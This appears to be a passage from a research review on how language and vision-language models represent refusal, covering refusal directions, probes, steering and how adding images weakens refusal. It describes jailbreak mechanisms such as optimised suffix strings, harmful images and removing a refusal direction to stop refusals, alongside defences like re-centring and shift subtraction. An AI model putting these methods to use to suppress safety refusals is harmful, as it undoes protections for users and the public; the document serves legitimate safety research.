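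Projections are cheap to calculate, so researchers can plot them for every layer and look for the depth at which refused and answered inputs separate. D'Incà and colleagues summarise this as a *separation score*, the average cosine for unsafe inputs minus the average for safe ones:

$$\text{Sep}^{(l)} = \overline{\cos}(h^{(l)}_{\text{unsafe}}, \hat r^{(l)}) - \overline{\cos}(h^{(l)}_{\text{safe}}, \hat r^{(l)})$$

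A single cosine means little without other values to compare it with. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the average cosine between its refusal direction and new instructions, which was 0.57 for instructions the model refused and −0.14 for those it accepted. A value of 0.1 is therefore low in that setting.

Arditi and colleagues used the cosine to study a jailbreak of Qwen 1.8B that adds an optimised string of text to the end of a harmful request. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with the optimised string, and with random strings of the same length. At the last token, the cosine with the refusal direction stayed high for the requests alone and with random strings, but with the optimised string it fell to about the level of harmless requests. The results with random strings show that adding text of that length isn't enough to cause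 the drop. The test covers only one model and one string, and it doesn't show that the drop caused the jailbreak.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on the activations of one layer. For a label such as "harmful", it learns weights $w$ and a constant $k$ that turn an activation into a probability:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + k)}}$$

A projection measures position along a direction the researcher has already chosen, while a probe is trained to find the direction that best separates the labels. A probe can therefore detect harmfulness that is unrelated to the refusal direction. Zou and colleagues trained probes on every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. Probes on the middle layers identified unsafe text with about 90% accuracy on inputs not used in training. The probes were much less accurate on inputs with images, and this result is part of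 a dispute over whether the models recognise the harm.

A probe has to be tested on new inputs, because in 4,096 dimensions a flat boundary can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, even if their labels are random. A probe can also rely on length or wording if the harmful requests in a collection are shorter or begin with the same few verbs. Testing it on a different collection helps to expose this. A probe can fail even when the information is present, because the information may be in a form that no flat boundary captures, or the training set may have been too small.

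For a quick impression of a layer, researchers usually plot its activations along the first two directions found by *principal component analysis* (PCA), which are the directions along which the activations vary most. The refusal direction may not be one of them. If activations differ much more between inputs with and without an image than between refused and answered inputs, the plot will mainly show which inputs have an image. Groups that overlap in the plot may still be far apart in the dimensions it leaves out.

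The other common method, t-SNE, arranges the points so that near neighbours in the full space stay near neighbours on the plot. It does not preserve large distances, so the gap between two clusters is a poor measure of how different they are. The mapping is also nonlinear, so a straight line on the plot has no fixed counterpart in the activations. Zou and colleagues draw such a line between safe and unsafe text at layer 15, but their probes are better evidence for a boundary.

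Researchers can also read an intermediate layer through the output vocabulary, a method known as the *logit lens*. Normally the model converts only its final activation into scores for the next token. Here the researcher applies the same conversion to layer $l$,

$$z^{(l)} = W_U \,\text{norm}(h^{(l)})$$

where $W_U$ is the output matrix and norm is the model's final rescaling step. The scores show which words the model would favour if it stopped at that layer. If "Sorry" leads at layer 20 and "Here" at layer 28, something between them may have overturned a refusal.

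To turn these scores into one number, a researcher could use a measure that Arditi and colleagues apply to the final output. They list the tokens with which a model usually begins its refusals, add up their probabilities to get $P$, and take the log-odds:

$$m = \log \frac{P}{1 - P}$$

A probability of 50% gives a score of 0, and 90% gives about 2.2. The list of refusal words has to suit the model. For Gemma it contains only "I", as in "I cannot", so a helpful reply that begins "I suggest" would also count towards refusal. The logit lens can also miss information in early and middle layers, which may store it in a form that the output matrix cannot decode. A refusal signal may therefore be present at layer 10 even if no refusal word appears there.

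### Changing a layer to see what the model uses

*Masking attention* tests whether information travels from one part of the input to another. The researcher zeroes the attention weights from the last token to the visual tokens at chosen layers and checks whether the model refuses again. If it does, the image was affecting refusal through those connections.

Blocking attention to the image also increases attention to the text, because attention weights add up to one. If the image had received 60% of the attention and the text 40%, the weight on each word would become two and a half times as large. Refusal might then return partly because the harmful words received more weight, and not only because the image was blocked. Blocking the same amount of attention to harmless text would be a useful control. If refusal does not return, the image could still be the cause, since the word tokens may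 have picked up information from it at earlier layers and can still pass it on.

Observing attention weights alone gives weaker evidence. A layer calculates attention several times in parallel, in units called heads. When Arditi and colleagues studied the optimised string, they selected the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. With the string present, these heads attended less to the harmful request and more to the string, and they contributed less to refusal. This suggests how the string could have suppressed refusal, but the team did not test the explanation by blocking the attention.

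Steering adds a direction to the model's activations, or removes one, while the model runs. If removing a direction stops refusals, the model's refusals depended on something in it. If adding it produces refusals, the direction is sufficient to cause them under those conditions. Neither result shows that ordinary inputs work in the same way, because a large change can produce activations that no real request would. The results also don't show that the direction is the only one that works. Steering experiments therefore need random directions as a control, and harmless requests to check whether the model has started to refuse everything.

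### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

If harmfulness and refusal nearly always occur together, one direction will seem to represent both. Zhao and colleagues separated the two by examining harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They studied the text models Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B, and read activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last formatting token before the reply.

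The formatting tokens affect refusal even though they add nothing to the request. When the researchers left them out, the refusal rate on AdvBench requests fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. The models apparently form part of the refusal signal while processing these tokens.

At the end of the user's request, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, but by the last formatting token they grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse. Activations for harmful requests that the model would answer were closer to those for refused harmful requests at the first position, and closer to those for accepted harmless requests at the second. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. In Llama-2, the grouping by refusal appeared only in later layers.

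Zhao and colleagues then calculated a harmfulness direction at the earlier position and a refusal direction at the later one. In Llama-2, the cosine between them averaged only about 0.1, but adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3, adding the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. So a direction that causes refusal when added may represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of the two.

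To tell the harmfulness and refusal directions apart, the researchers added a question to each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Subtracting the directions from harmful requests gave matching results.

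This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model judges a request, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not. "No" can also express refusal, so the refusal direction may push the model towards that answer regardless of how it judges the request, which would hide any change in its judgment. A test with neutral answers, such as "A" and "B", would avoid this problem.

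A jailbreak can weaken one of the two signals without weakening the other. In the text models, some optimised strings and prompt templates suppressed refusal while the activations still indicated harmfulness, and some persuasive rewordings weakened both signals. A central disagreement about vision-language models is whether images suppress only refusal or weaken both signals.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

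Models also decline harmless requests, for example when asked to do something they can't, such as eat a meal, or when the request leaves out a necessary detail. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including crime, hate speech, unqualified advice, incomplete questions and mistaken refusals of harmless requests. They used three text models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

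The directions differed considerably. In Gemma-2 9B, the cosine between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Yet adding almost any of them had a similar effect. On a test set where the unsteered models refused half of the harmful and half of the harmless requests, all 11 directions raised both shares above 90% in Gemma. The refusals differed mainly in wording. The direction from incomplete questions produced brief expressions of confusion, while those from safety refusals produced warnings about harm. In Qwen 7B, however, the direction from incomplete questions left both refusal rates at about 50%.

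Removing directions gave less uniform results. The table shows the share of refusals that disappeared on a test set covering all 11 kinds.

| Model | Removing one kind's direction | Removing a direction averaged over all 11 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.9% to 73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 14.1% to 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.0% to 14.1% | 81.1% |

A simple model can produce all three patterns. Suppose each kind of refusal $k$ shifts activations by a shared part $b$ and a part $a_k$ specific to that kind, all of length one and at right angles to each other. The direction for kind $k$, compared with answered harmless requests, is

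$$r_k = b + a_k$$

Two such directions have a cosine of 0.5, within the range that Joad and colleagues found. Adding any one of them adds the whole of $b$, so they all produce refusals. But removing $r_1$ from a request of kind 2 leaves

$$(b + a_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}(b + a_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}b + a_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}a_1$$

and the remaining half of $b$ may be enough for a refusal. Averaging over all 11 kinds gives $b + \frac{1}{11}\sum_k a_k$, and removing this direction takes away the whole of $b$ for every kind. A cosine of 0.5 is therefore compatible with a single shared refusal component, hidden by differences in what the requests are about.

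The researchers reached a similar account using sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a small number of active features. They found some features common to many kinds of refusal and others specific to one or a few. Adding the shared and specific features for a kind of refusal raised refusal rates, while adding random features had a much weaker effect. They did this analysis only on Gemma and Llama, at the few layers for which suitable autoencoders were available.

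The specific parts may be small when all the refusals concern harm. Zhao and colleagues found that refusal directions were similar across categories of harmful request, while harmfulness directions varied more. Joad and colleagues found that safety refusals resembled each other more than they resembled refusals due to missing information or capabilities.

Another objection is that a direction that works in a steering experiment may be only one of many. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), whose work *Minionese* (2026) summarises, found families of directions that can control refusal. These families form cones: if $v_1$ and $v_2$ are two of the edges, then any combination $\lambda_1 v_1 + \lambda_2 v_2$ with non-negative weights, not both zero, also lies in the cone and can affect refusal.

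### What remains of the single direction

In many text models, researchers can calculate one direction that strongly affects whether the model refuses, as Arditi and colleagues found. The averaged direction of Joad and colleagues is another example. Their 11 separate directions may also help explain why the original method worked, since Arditi and colleagues averaged over many subjects by drawing harmful instructions from several collections. The stronger claim that refusal is one thing in one place does not hold up, because the direction depends on the comparison set and the token position, other directions can have the same effect, and harmfulness has at least partly its own representation.

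This limits what a fall in the projection can show about a vision-language model. Suppose an image lowers the projection of the harmful request in the two-dimensional example from 3.5 to 1. If the direction came from comparing refused and answered harmful requests of similar severity, the signal associated with refusal has weakened. If it came from comparing harmful and harmless requests, the same fall could mean that the model no longer represents the request as harmful. In both cases, only an intervention can show whether the fall caused the model to answer.

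## How adding an image displaces the model's activations

An image can affect the first word of a reply only by changing the activation of the last input token. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2025) examines that change in three models built on the text model Vicuna: LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and ShareGPT4V-7B. It uses VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless photograph not needed for the answer. The models received each request in five versions: with its photograph, with a blank image, with the photograph obscured by random noise, with a caption instead of the photograph, and alone. The table shows the share of replies that a model judge rated unsafe.

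| Model | Photograph | Blank image | Noise | Caption | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.53% | 56.87% | 57.21% | 5.52% | 1.91% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.80% | 38.51% | 32.88% | 1.25% | 0.68% |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 57.09% | 52.36% | 55.29% | 5.32% | 4.13% |

A blank image weakened refusal almost as much as the photograph did, and in LLaVA-1.5-13B it weakened it more, so what the pictures showed mattered little here. Captions raised the unsafe share by less than four percentage points, so a longer input that describes a scene is not enough to produce the effect. The gap was smaller on a second set of 330 text jailbreaks paired with everyday photographs, where LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe replies to 21.52% of prompts with a photograph and 12.73% without one.

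The team then plotted the final-layer activations along their first two principal components. Inputs with an image, even a blank one, fell in a different region from inputs without one. They attribute this to the separate training of the image encoder and the language model, which leaves image and text vectors in different regions. In their account, the language model learned to refuse requests in the text region, and adding an image moves a request out of that region.

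The plot is weak evidence for the last step, because activations can differ without affecting refusal. The final layer determines the first word of the reply, and on VLSafe the models refused nearly every request without an image but answered many with one, so part of the separation may reflect what the models were about to write. On the second set, where they refused most prompts with or without an image, the two groups still separated, though less clearly. This suggests the presence of an image accounts for at least some of the distance.

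### Choosing a baseline

The *image-induced shift* at layer $l$ is the activation with the image minus the activation for a text-only version of the same request:

$$\Delta^{(l)}(x) = h^{(l)}(x) - h^{(l)}(x_0)$$

The text-only version $x_0$ is the baseline, and there are several ways to write it.

| Baseline | Studies | What the shift contains |
|---|---|---|
| Same words, image removed | Wei and colleagues | everything the image adds, including its content |
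| Same words, caption instead of the image | Zou and colleagues | mainly the change of format, plus whatever the caption gets wrong |
| A typed request with the same meaning | Guo and colleagues, Wang and colleagues | the change of format, plus any change of wording |

Suppose an image shifts the activation by $m$ because it is an image and by $c$ because of what it shows, and a caption shifts it by $c'$. The activations with and without the image then differ by $m + c$. If a caption replaces the image, the difference is $m + c - c'$, which is close to $m$ if the caption describes the image well. Liu, Shang and colleagues instead isolate $m$ by comparing a request with a blank image to the same request without an image.

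The best baseline depends on whether the harm is in the text or the image. If the typed text states the whole harmful request, removing the image leaves the request unchanged. But if a user attaches a photograph of the forbidden cake and types "How do I make this?", removing the photograph leaves a harmless question. The content $c$ then includes the harm, which should push the activation towards refusal, while $m$ may push it away. The two could cancel, leaving almost no shift along the refusal direction even though the image had weakened refusal.

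If a study compares a neutral question plus an image with the original typed request, the shift it measures includes the effect of the change in wording, which can be large. D'Incà and colleagues gave models the harmful images from HADES, once with the original harmful text and once with a neutral question about the activity in the image. With the neutral question, the refusal rate fell from 89.4% to 17.2% in Molmo2, an 8-billion-parameter model, and from 94.7% to 62.0% in Qwen3-VL. The images were the same in both conditions, so they can't have caused the fall by themselves. The pairs that Guo and colleagues use probably also differ in wording to some extent, since many inputs in Omni-SafetyBench have typed text that merely refers to the picture.

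### Splitting the shift into two parts

In the two-dimensional example, the refused average was (4, 0), the answered average was (0, 0), and the harmful request typed as text was at (3.5, 0.2). Suppose that adding an image moves it to (1.5, 3.2). The shift is

$$\Delta = (1.5, 3.2) - (3.5, 0.2) = (-2, 3)$$

Any shift splits into a part along the refusal direction and a part at right angles to it:

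$$\Delta = (\hat r \cdot \Delta)\,\hat r + \Delta_\perp, \qquad (-2, 3) = (-2, 0) + (0, 3)$$

The image lowered the refusal coordinate by 2 and changed the rest of the activation by 3. A researcher can subtract the whole shift or either part of it.

| Subtracted | Result | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The whole shift, (−2, 3) | (3.5, 0.2) | The refusal coordinate recovers, but nothing from the picture remains. |
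| The part along the refusal axis, (−2, 0) | (3.5, 3.2) | The refusal coordinate recovers and the rest of the shift stays. |
| The part at right angles, (0, 3) | (1.5, 0.2) | The refusal coordinate stays at 1.5, so any recovery must come in later layers. |

Zou and colleagues remove the part along their safety axis, and Guo and colleagues remove a part at right angles to refusal. Liu, Shang and colleagues use a different subtraction. They assume that the harmful part of the shift is the part that any image would cause, so they measure it with a meaningless image and subtract only that:

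$$h' = h(x, \text{image}) - \alpha\,[\,h(x, \text{blank}) - h(x)\,]$$

If a blank image moves the text request by (−1.8, 2), then correcting with $\alpha = 1$ gives (3.3, 1.2). This restores most of the refusal coordinate and keeps the (−0.2, 1) that came from the picture's content. One of the paper's later formulas has the opposite sign, which would add the shift a second time, but the derivation makes clear that the shift should be subtracted. Applying the correction to each request separately reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of unsafe responses on VLSafe from 61.53% to 3.15%.

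Wei and colleagues measured how much of the shift points towards compliance. With $d$ for the compliance direction scaled to length one, they calculate

$$\tilde s = \frac{\Delta \cdot d}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

In the example, $d = (-1, 0)$, so $\tilde s = 2/\sqrt{13} \approx 0.55$. In the middle and deep layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, $\tilde s$ was larger for harmful requests that the model answered than for those it refused, and close to zero for harmless inputs.

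The compliance direction points from refused to answered inputs in HADES, so answered inputs from HADES had to lie further along it. The same pattern on MM-SafetyBench is better evidence, because the team did not use that dataset to calculate the direction.

They also covered the HADES pictures with different amounts of noise. The more of the harmful picture remained visible, the further the activations shifted towards compliance and the more often the attack succeeded. Noise had made little difference on VLSafe. The two results are compatible because the VLSafe photographs are harmless and aren't needed to answer the request, while the HADES pictures illustrate it. Any image seems to weaken refusal in these older models, and a relevant harmful picture can weaken it further.

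### Drift at right angles to refusal

An image may also weaken refusal through the part of the shift that does not change the refusal coordinate. Guo and colleagues studied this in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Instruct, which all accept audio as well as images, and they call the effect they found *Safety Geometry Collapse*.

Their refusal direction $r$ separates refused from answered harmful text. To measure the effect of format, they took 472 harmful requests from Omni-SafetyBench in all available formats, subtracted the activation for the typed version from the activation for each other version, and averaged the differences. This average, $g_{\text{raw}}$, still has a component along $r$. Removing that component gives the *drift direction*:

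$$g = g_{\text{raw}} - \frac{g_{\text{raw}} \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}\, r$$

If $g_{\text{raw}}$ were (−2, 3), $g$ would be (0, 3). Every input has two coordinates, $h \cdot r$ for refusal and $h \cdot g$ for drift. When the team plotted them for the middle layers of MiniCPM-o-4.5, each input format fell in its own range of drift, and images without text or sound drifted furthest. Refused and answered inputs were separated along the refusal axis when drift was small, but they overlapped more as drift grew.

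To put a number on the overlap, the researchers take harmful inputs with similar drift and compare the refusal projections of those the model refused with those it answered. For each input, let $a$ be its average distance from the others in its own group and $b$ its average distance from the other group. Its silhouette value is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

The average of these values is the *conditional refusal separability*, which ranges from −1 to 1. The following invented projections show how it behaves.

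| | Refused inputs | Answered inputs | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drift | 3 and 4 | 0 and 1 | 0.66 |
| Large drift | 1.5 and 2.5 | 1 and 2 | −0.25 |

A cut-off at 2 sorts all four inputs correctly when drift is small, but no cut-off does when drift is large. In all three models, separability fell and the attack success rate rose as drift increased. These measurements come from late layers, such as layer 35 of 36 in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B.

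The link between drift and failed refusals could come from differences between input formats rather than from drift itself. Each format has its own range of drift, so inputs with small and large drift are mostly in different formats. Formats also differ in how they divide the harm between words and pictures and in how easily the model can read them, and either difference could make refusal less reliable. Comparing small and large drift within a single format would separate the two explanations.

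The refusal signal can also remain when separability is low. The models still refused some of the inputs with large drift. If the refusal direction from text can't distinguish these from the answered ones one layer before the end, some other part of the activation must carry the difference. Separability may therefore have collapsed partly because the text direction doesn't capture the refusal signal in these inputs.

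### Recovery in later layers

To test whether drift causes failed refusals, Guo and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the drift direction at every layer while the model processed the input:

$$h' = h - \lambda g$$

Since $g$ is at right angles to $r$, the subtraction does not change the refusal projection at the layer where it takes place:

$$r \cdot h' = r \cdot h - \lambda\,(r \cdot g) = r \cdot h$$

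Even so, the attack success rate generally fell as $\lambda$ increased. In Qwen3-Omni-30B, inputs that combined formats moved closer to the text region, and refused and answered inputs became easier to tell apart along the refusal direction. These results are much better evidence than the correlation that drift plays a causal role. A small correction slightly improved accuracy on some ordinary multimodal tests, while a large one reduced it, presumably by removing information the model needed.

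It leaves open how refusal recovers. Later layers may produce a stronger refusal signal once the activation is closer to those for text. A simpler possibility is that the recovery requires no new computation by the model. A layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so a change at one layer is still present at the next, where the refusal direction is slightly different. If that direction is (0.98, −0.2), subtracting (0, 3) raises the projection onto it by 0.6.

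The team's next measurement helps to distinguish the two. They applied a small correction, with $\lambda = 0.1$, and calculated how far the refusal projection had moved by a later layer:

$$S = \frac{r \cdot (\tilde h - h_0)}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

Here $\tilde h$ is the later activation with the correction and $h_0$ is the one without it. In the middle and late layers of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, harmful inputs moved towards refusal much more than harmless ones. Harmful inputs that the model had originally answered moved more than those it had refused. Guo and colleagues call this *self-rectification*.

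Simple carry-over would add the same amount to every input, so it can't explain the difference between harmful and harmless inputs. The later layers must respond to the two differently, so the activation still contains some information about the harm.

It is less certain that harmful inputs consistently move *towards* refusal. The researchers also used $S$ to sort harmful inputs from harmless ones, and fitted a cut-off for each of nine combinations of model and input type. All nine are negative, from about −0.14 to −8.0. For images with text in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B the cut-off is −0.34, so an input that scores −0.2 counts as strongly self-rectifying although it has moved slightly away from refusal. The scores therefore separate harmful inputs from harmless ones more reliably than they show a return to refusal.

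The groups also come from different collections. The team converted the harmless inputs to the same formats as the harmful ones, but subject and wording may still differ, and either could affect $S$. Subtracting a random direction of the same length, also at right angles to refusal, would show whether the effect is specific to the drift direction. The drift direction is an average over images, sound and video, which the team lists as a limitation, so part of what it removes from an image input may have nothing to do with images.

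### Refusal directions from text applied to images

D'Incà and colleagues took a more direct route and asked whether a refusal direction calculated only from text works on images. They calculated the direction from up to 100 refused harmful instructions and as many accepted harmless ones, then asked models to caption safe and unsafe images while steering them:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r$$

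This amplifies whatever refusal signal is already present. A positive projection grows and pushes the model towards refusing, while a negative one becomes more negative and pushes it away from refusing.

In most layers of Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL 3.5, steering made the models refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones. The refusal direction evidently transfers at least partly from text to images, even though it was found without unsafe images. But in many layers, steering also made the models refuse too many safe images. At layer 10, it made Gemma 3 refuse 96.4% of them.

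The activations suggest why. In Gemma 3, safe and unsafe images both had large positive projections onto the refusal direction, so the formula pushed both towards refusal. The separation score between the two was close to zero, and it was only slightly higher in the other two models. The projection mostly reflected that the input was an image.

To remove that common component, the team used plain images in random colours. These have the format of an image but show nothing. They averaged the activations for the plain images and subtracted the average $\mu_{\text{plain}}$ from the activation for each real image:

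$$h_c = h - \mu_{\text{plain}}$$

After this re-centring, unsafe images lay towards the refused text and safe images towards the accepted text, and the separation score rose across layers in all three models. The plain images play the same part as the blank image in the study by Liu, Shang and colleagues, but D'Incà and colleagues use the re-centred activation to decide whether, and how far, to move the original activation along the refusal direction. They do not pass the re-centred activation itself to the next layer.

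The full method, MARS, steers at one chosen layer, and only if the re-centred projection is positive. For five models, the table lists the refusal rate for safe images first, then for unsafe images.

| Model | No steering | Steering without re-centring | Steering with re-centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2 | 0.1% / 0.2% | 99.2% / 97.1% | 7.3% / 68.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 0.5% / 11.2% | 63.9% / 72.8% | 10.3% / 70.4% |
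| Qwen3-VL | 0.1% / 14.2% | 14.8% / 97.9% | 2.2% / 78.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.1% / 22.9% | 5.3% / 66.4% | 0.6% / 51.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.1% / 18.2% | 4.0% / 26.4% | 1.3% / 43.3% |

Models differ a lot in how much they need re-centring. Without it, Molmo2 refused nearly everything, while Qwen3-VL already refused unsafe images far more often than safe ones. Re-centring made both Qwen models refuse fewer safe images, but also fewer unsafe ones. Estimating the common component takes little data. With 8 plain images instead of 128, Molmo2 refused 4.4% of safe images and 63.7% of unsafe ones, so plain images of different colours must affect the model in much the same way.

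Steering Molmo2 without re-centring made it refuse almost all images, which implies that most of them had a positive projection. Yet without steering, Molmo2 refused only 0.2% of unsafe images. A positive projection is therefore not enough to make a model refuse. The projection has to be high relative to some baseline, which for an image is probably the projection of other images.

Transfer does not require a model to refuse most harmful text instructions. LLaVA-1.5-13B refused only 33% of them, which left 33 examples for calculating the direction. Steering with MARS still raised its refusal rate on unsafe images by 28.1 percentage points.

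### How an image can look both safer and closer to refusal

Zou and colleagues found that adding an image to a harmful request moves its activations towards the safe side of the text activations, an effect they call safety perception distortion. They measure position from a different starting point than the study that found images of every kind project onto the refusal direction, so the apparent contradiction between the two results may not be real.

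Suppose that every activation in the two-dimensional example has an extra 5 on the refusal axis, as it might if all inputs shared some constant component. The refused average is now (9, 0), the answered average is (5, 0), and the image moves the harmful request from (8.5, 0.2) to (6.5, 3.2). Compared with its text version, the request has moved 2 units towards the answered average, and it has crossed the midpoint at 7. By this measure the image makes it look safer. But its cosine with the refusal direction, measured from the origin, is

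$$\frac{6.5}{\sqrt{6.5^2 + 3.2^2}} \approx 0.90$$

so it also points strongly towards refusal. A harmless image at (6, 3.2) has a cosine of 0.88, almost the same. Both findings can hold for the same activations.

If plain images average (6.2, 3.1), re-centring moves the harmful input to (0.3, 0.1) and the harmless one to (−0.2, 0.1). Their cosines become 0.95 and −0.89, and the separation score rises from 0.01 to 1.84. Re-centring reveals a difference that the common component had hidden, but the two inputs are still half a unit apart, so the higher score does not mean that the model has a stronger signal. The refusal rates under steering are better evidence that the difference is useful.

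The studies differ in other ways that could matter. Zou and colleagues analysed LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, while D'Incà and colleagues examined newer models, and the common component may point in different directions in different models. Zou and colleagues paired requests with related images and used captions as the baseline. D'Incà and colleagues only had the models caption a picture, and had no text version to compare with.

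The choice of refusal direction probably matters less here, because both directions come from comparing harmful with harmless text. But Zou and colleagues included captions in their text, while the other direction came from short instructions, so each may also reflect features of the particular text used to compute it. Calculating both measures for the same images in one model would show how much of the disagreement is real.

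The study by Guo and colleagues also uses a different direction, one that separates harmful requests the model refuses from those it answers. An image could move a request towards the answered side even if the request still looks harmful along a direction that separates harmful from harmless text.

### How far text and images share a refusal direction

Wang and colleagues used harmful and harmless requests to calculate a separate direction for each format in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The direction for requests written in an image had a cosine similarity of 0.941 with the direction for typed text, an angle of about 20 degrees. The similarity was 0.974 for sound and 0.896 for video. When a request combined typed text with another format, the similarity fell to between 0.73 and 0.86, and the direction vectors were shorter.

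Random vectors are a poor baseline for these values because two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$ in magnitude, so almost any real similarity looks large by comparison. Both formats also contained the same requests, with the images showing them as written text. If the model reads the text correctly, the difference between harmful and harmless requests should be similar in both formats, even if it represents the subject of the request more than refusal. The result does not show that photographs would give the same direction.

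Guo and colleagues compared refused and answered harmful inputs within each format of Omni-SafetyBench, rather than comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. The resulting directions were highly similar across formats in all three models, especially at the final layer. Similarity there is least surprising, because the final layer determines the first word, and refusals tend to begin with the same few words in any format. The similarity in earlier layers, which the team averaged over the last 12 or 16, is more informative.

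Steering experiments test whether the refusal direction also controls refusal when the input includes an image. Besides the captioning experiments with MARS, *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) tested ordinary questions about pictures. It reports that suppressing a refusal direction made Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-v1.6 and Phi-3-Vision decline fewer questions, and that amplifying it made them decline more. The answers they gave once it was suppressed generally matched the picture, so the models had the visual information even when they declined. Steering had a similar effect in all three models, although the arrangement of their activations differed markedly.

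*Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites evidence that the neurons involved in safety are shared unevenly across formats. Two formats could therefore have similar refusal directions but depend on partly different components to produce them.

Steering along a direction can also control refusal even when the picture has little influence. *Steering to Say No* (2026), which trains models to refuse configurable kinds of request, reports that images contributed only weakly to refusal under steering. It corrects this by calculating a separate shift from images alone, comparing those the model should refuse with those it should accept, and training the steering to follow that shift. The safe images that Gemma 3 refused at layer 10 illustrate the same risk, that pushing along a text direction can make a model refuse without making it better at recognising harmful pictures.

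## Failing to recognise harm, or recognising it without refusing

When an image moves a harmful request away from the activations that lead to refusal, the model may fail to recognise the harm, or recognise it and still not refuse. Zou and colleagues attribute this to safety perception distortion, in which the model misjudges the request as safe. Wei and colleagues argue that the model recognises the harm but the image prevents this from triggering a refusal. A defence has to improve the model's detection of harm in the first case and strengthen the link between detection and refusal in the second.

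### Premises and predictions

Both explanations start from the premise that the language backbone can distinguish harmful from harmless text, and that it refuses because of this. Failed recognition adds three steps:

- An image moves the activation of a harmful request towards the region of harmless text.
- Later layers treat the request as they would treat harmless text in that region.
- The model answers because, as far as those layers can tell, there is nothing to refuse.

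Recognition without refusal continues differently:

- Harmful requests with images remain separate from harmless ones.
- The image moves some of them out of the region of refused requests and into a third region.
- In this third region the activation still represents the harm, but refusal does not follow.

In the simplified description of activations, $c$ stands for a harmless text, $a$ for harm, $b$ for refusal and $m$ for the change that any image causes. With an image, a harmless request is at $c+m$ and a refused harmful request is at $c+m+a+b$. The explanations differ on where an answered harmful request lies.

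| | Failed recognition | Recognition without refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Answered harmful request with an image | $c+m$ | $c+m+a$ |
| Its difference from a harmless request with an image | none | $a$ |
| Its difference from a refused harmful request | $a+b$ | $b$ |
| A probe for harm | fails | succeeds |
| The reply | ordinary help | help, perhaps with a warning |
| Restoring the harm signal | brings refusal back | changes little |

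An image could also weaken $a$ by half and remove $b$ altogether, so the truth may be a mixture.

### Evidence that the model misses the harm

The probe experiments by Zou and colleagues used 160 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, in categories such as fraud and hate speech, and 160 harmless ones from LLaVA's training conversations. Each request came with a picture, a picture of writing, or both combined. For the text-only versions, a caption replaced the image. The team trained the probes on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and tested them on the remaining 32 of each.

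Probes for harm in the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B were about 90% accurate on text, but only about 65% accurate when trained and tested on inputs with images, where guessing would give 50%. With 64 test requests, the margin of error on the 65% is about plus or minus 12 percentage points, so the drop from 90% is probably real, but the layers may still contain more information about harm than 65% accuracy implies.

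When the team applied the text-trained probes to inputs with images, the probes labelled about 95% of the safe inputs and 70% of the unsafe ones as safe. This could happen without the image erasing the information, because a component common to all images, like the one D'Incà and colleagues subtracted, could shift harmful and harmless requests across the probe's boundary together. The 65% result is better evidence of lost information, because a probe trained on inputs with images could have adjusted to a common shift.

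When Zou and colleagues asked vision-language models to judge whether requests were harmful, answering yes or no, the models were less accurate on requests with images than on text-only requests.

Models also complied more often when images caused larger shifts towards the safe side. The researchers averaged the image-induced shift over a group of harmful requests and calculated its cosine similarity with the direction from unsafe to safe text. The similarity was above 0.7 for requests that the models answered and below 0.2 for those they refused. Blank images also produced a positive similarity and some successful attacks.

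Recognition without refusal predicts a similar correlation. The backbone refuses most harmful text in these categories, so the direction from unsafe to safe text is roughly $-(a+b)$. Suppose $a$ and $b$ have length one and are at right angles, and an image removes only $b$. The cosine is then

$$\frac{(-b)\cdot(-(a+b))}{\lVert b\rVert\,\lVert a+b\rVert} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

even though the harm signal is intact. A high cosine therefore cannot tell the two explanations apart.

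A more basic problem is that the typed text in these experiments was harmless and all the harm was in the image. A probe may fail on such an input because the image distorts the model's assessment of safety, or because the model failed to identify what the picture meant. The text-only versions didn't require the model to interpret a picture, since their captions already put its content into words.

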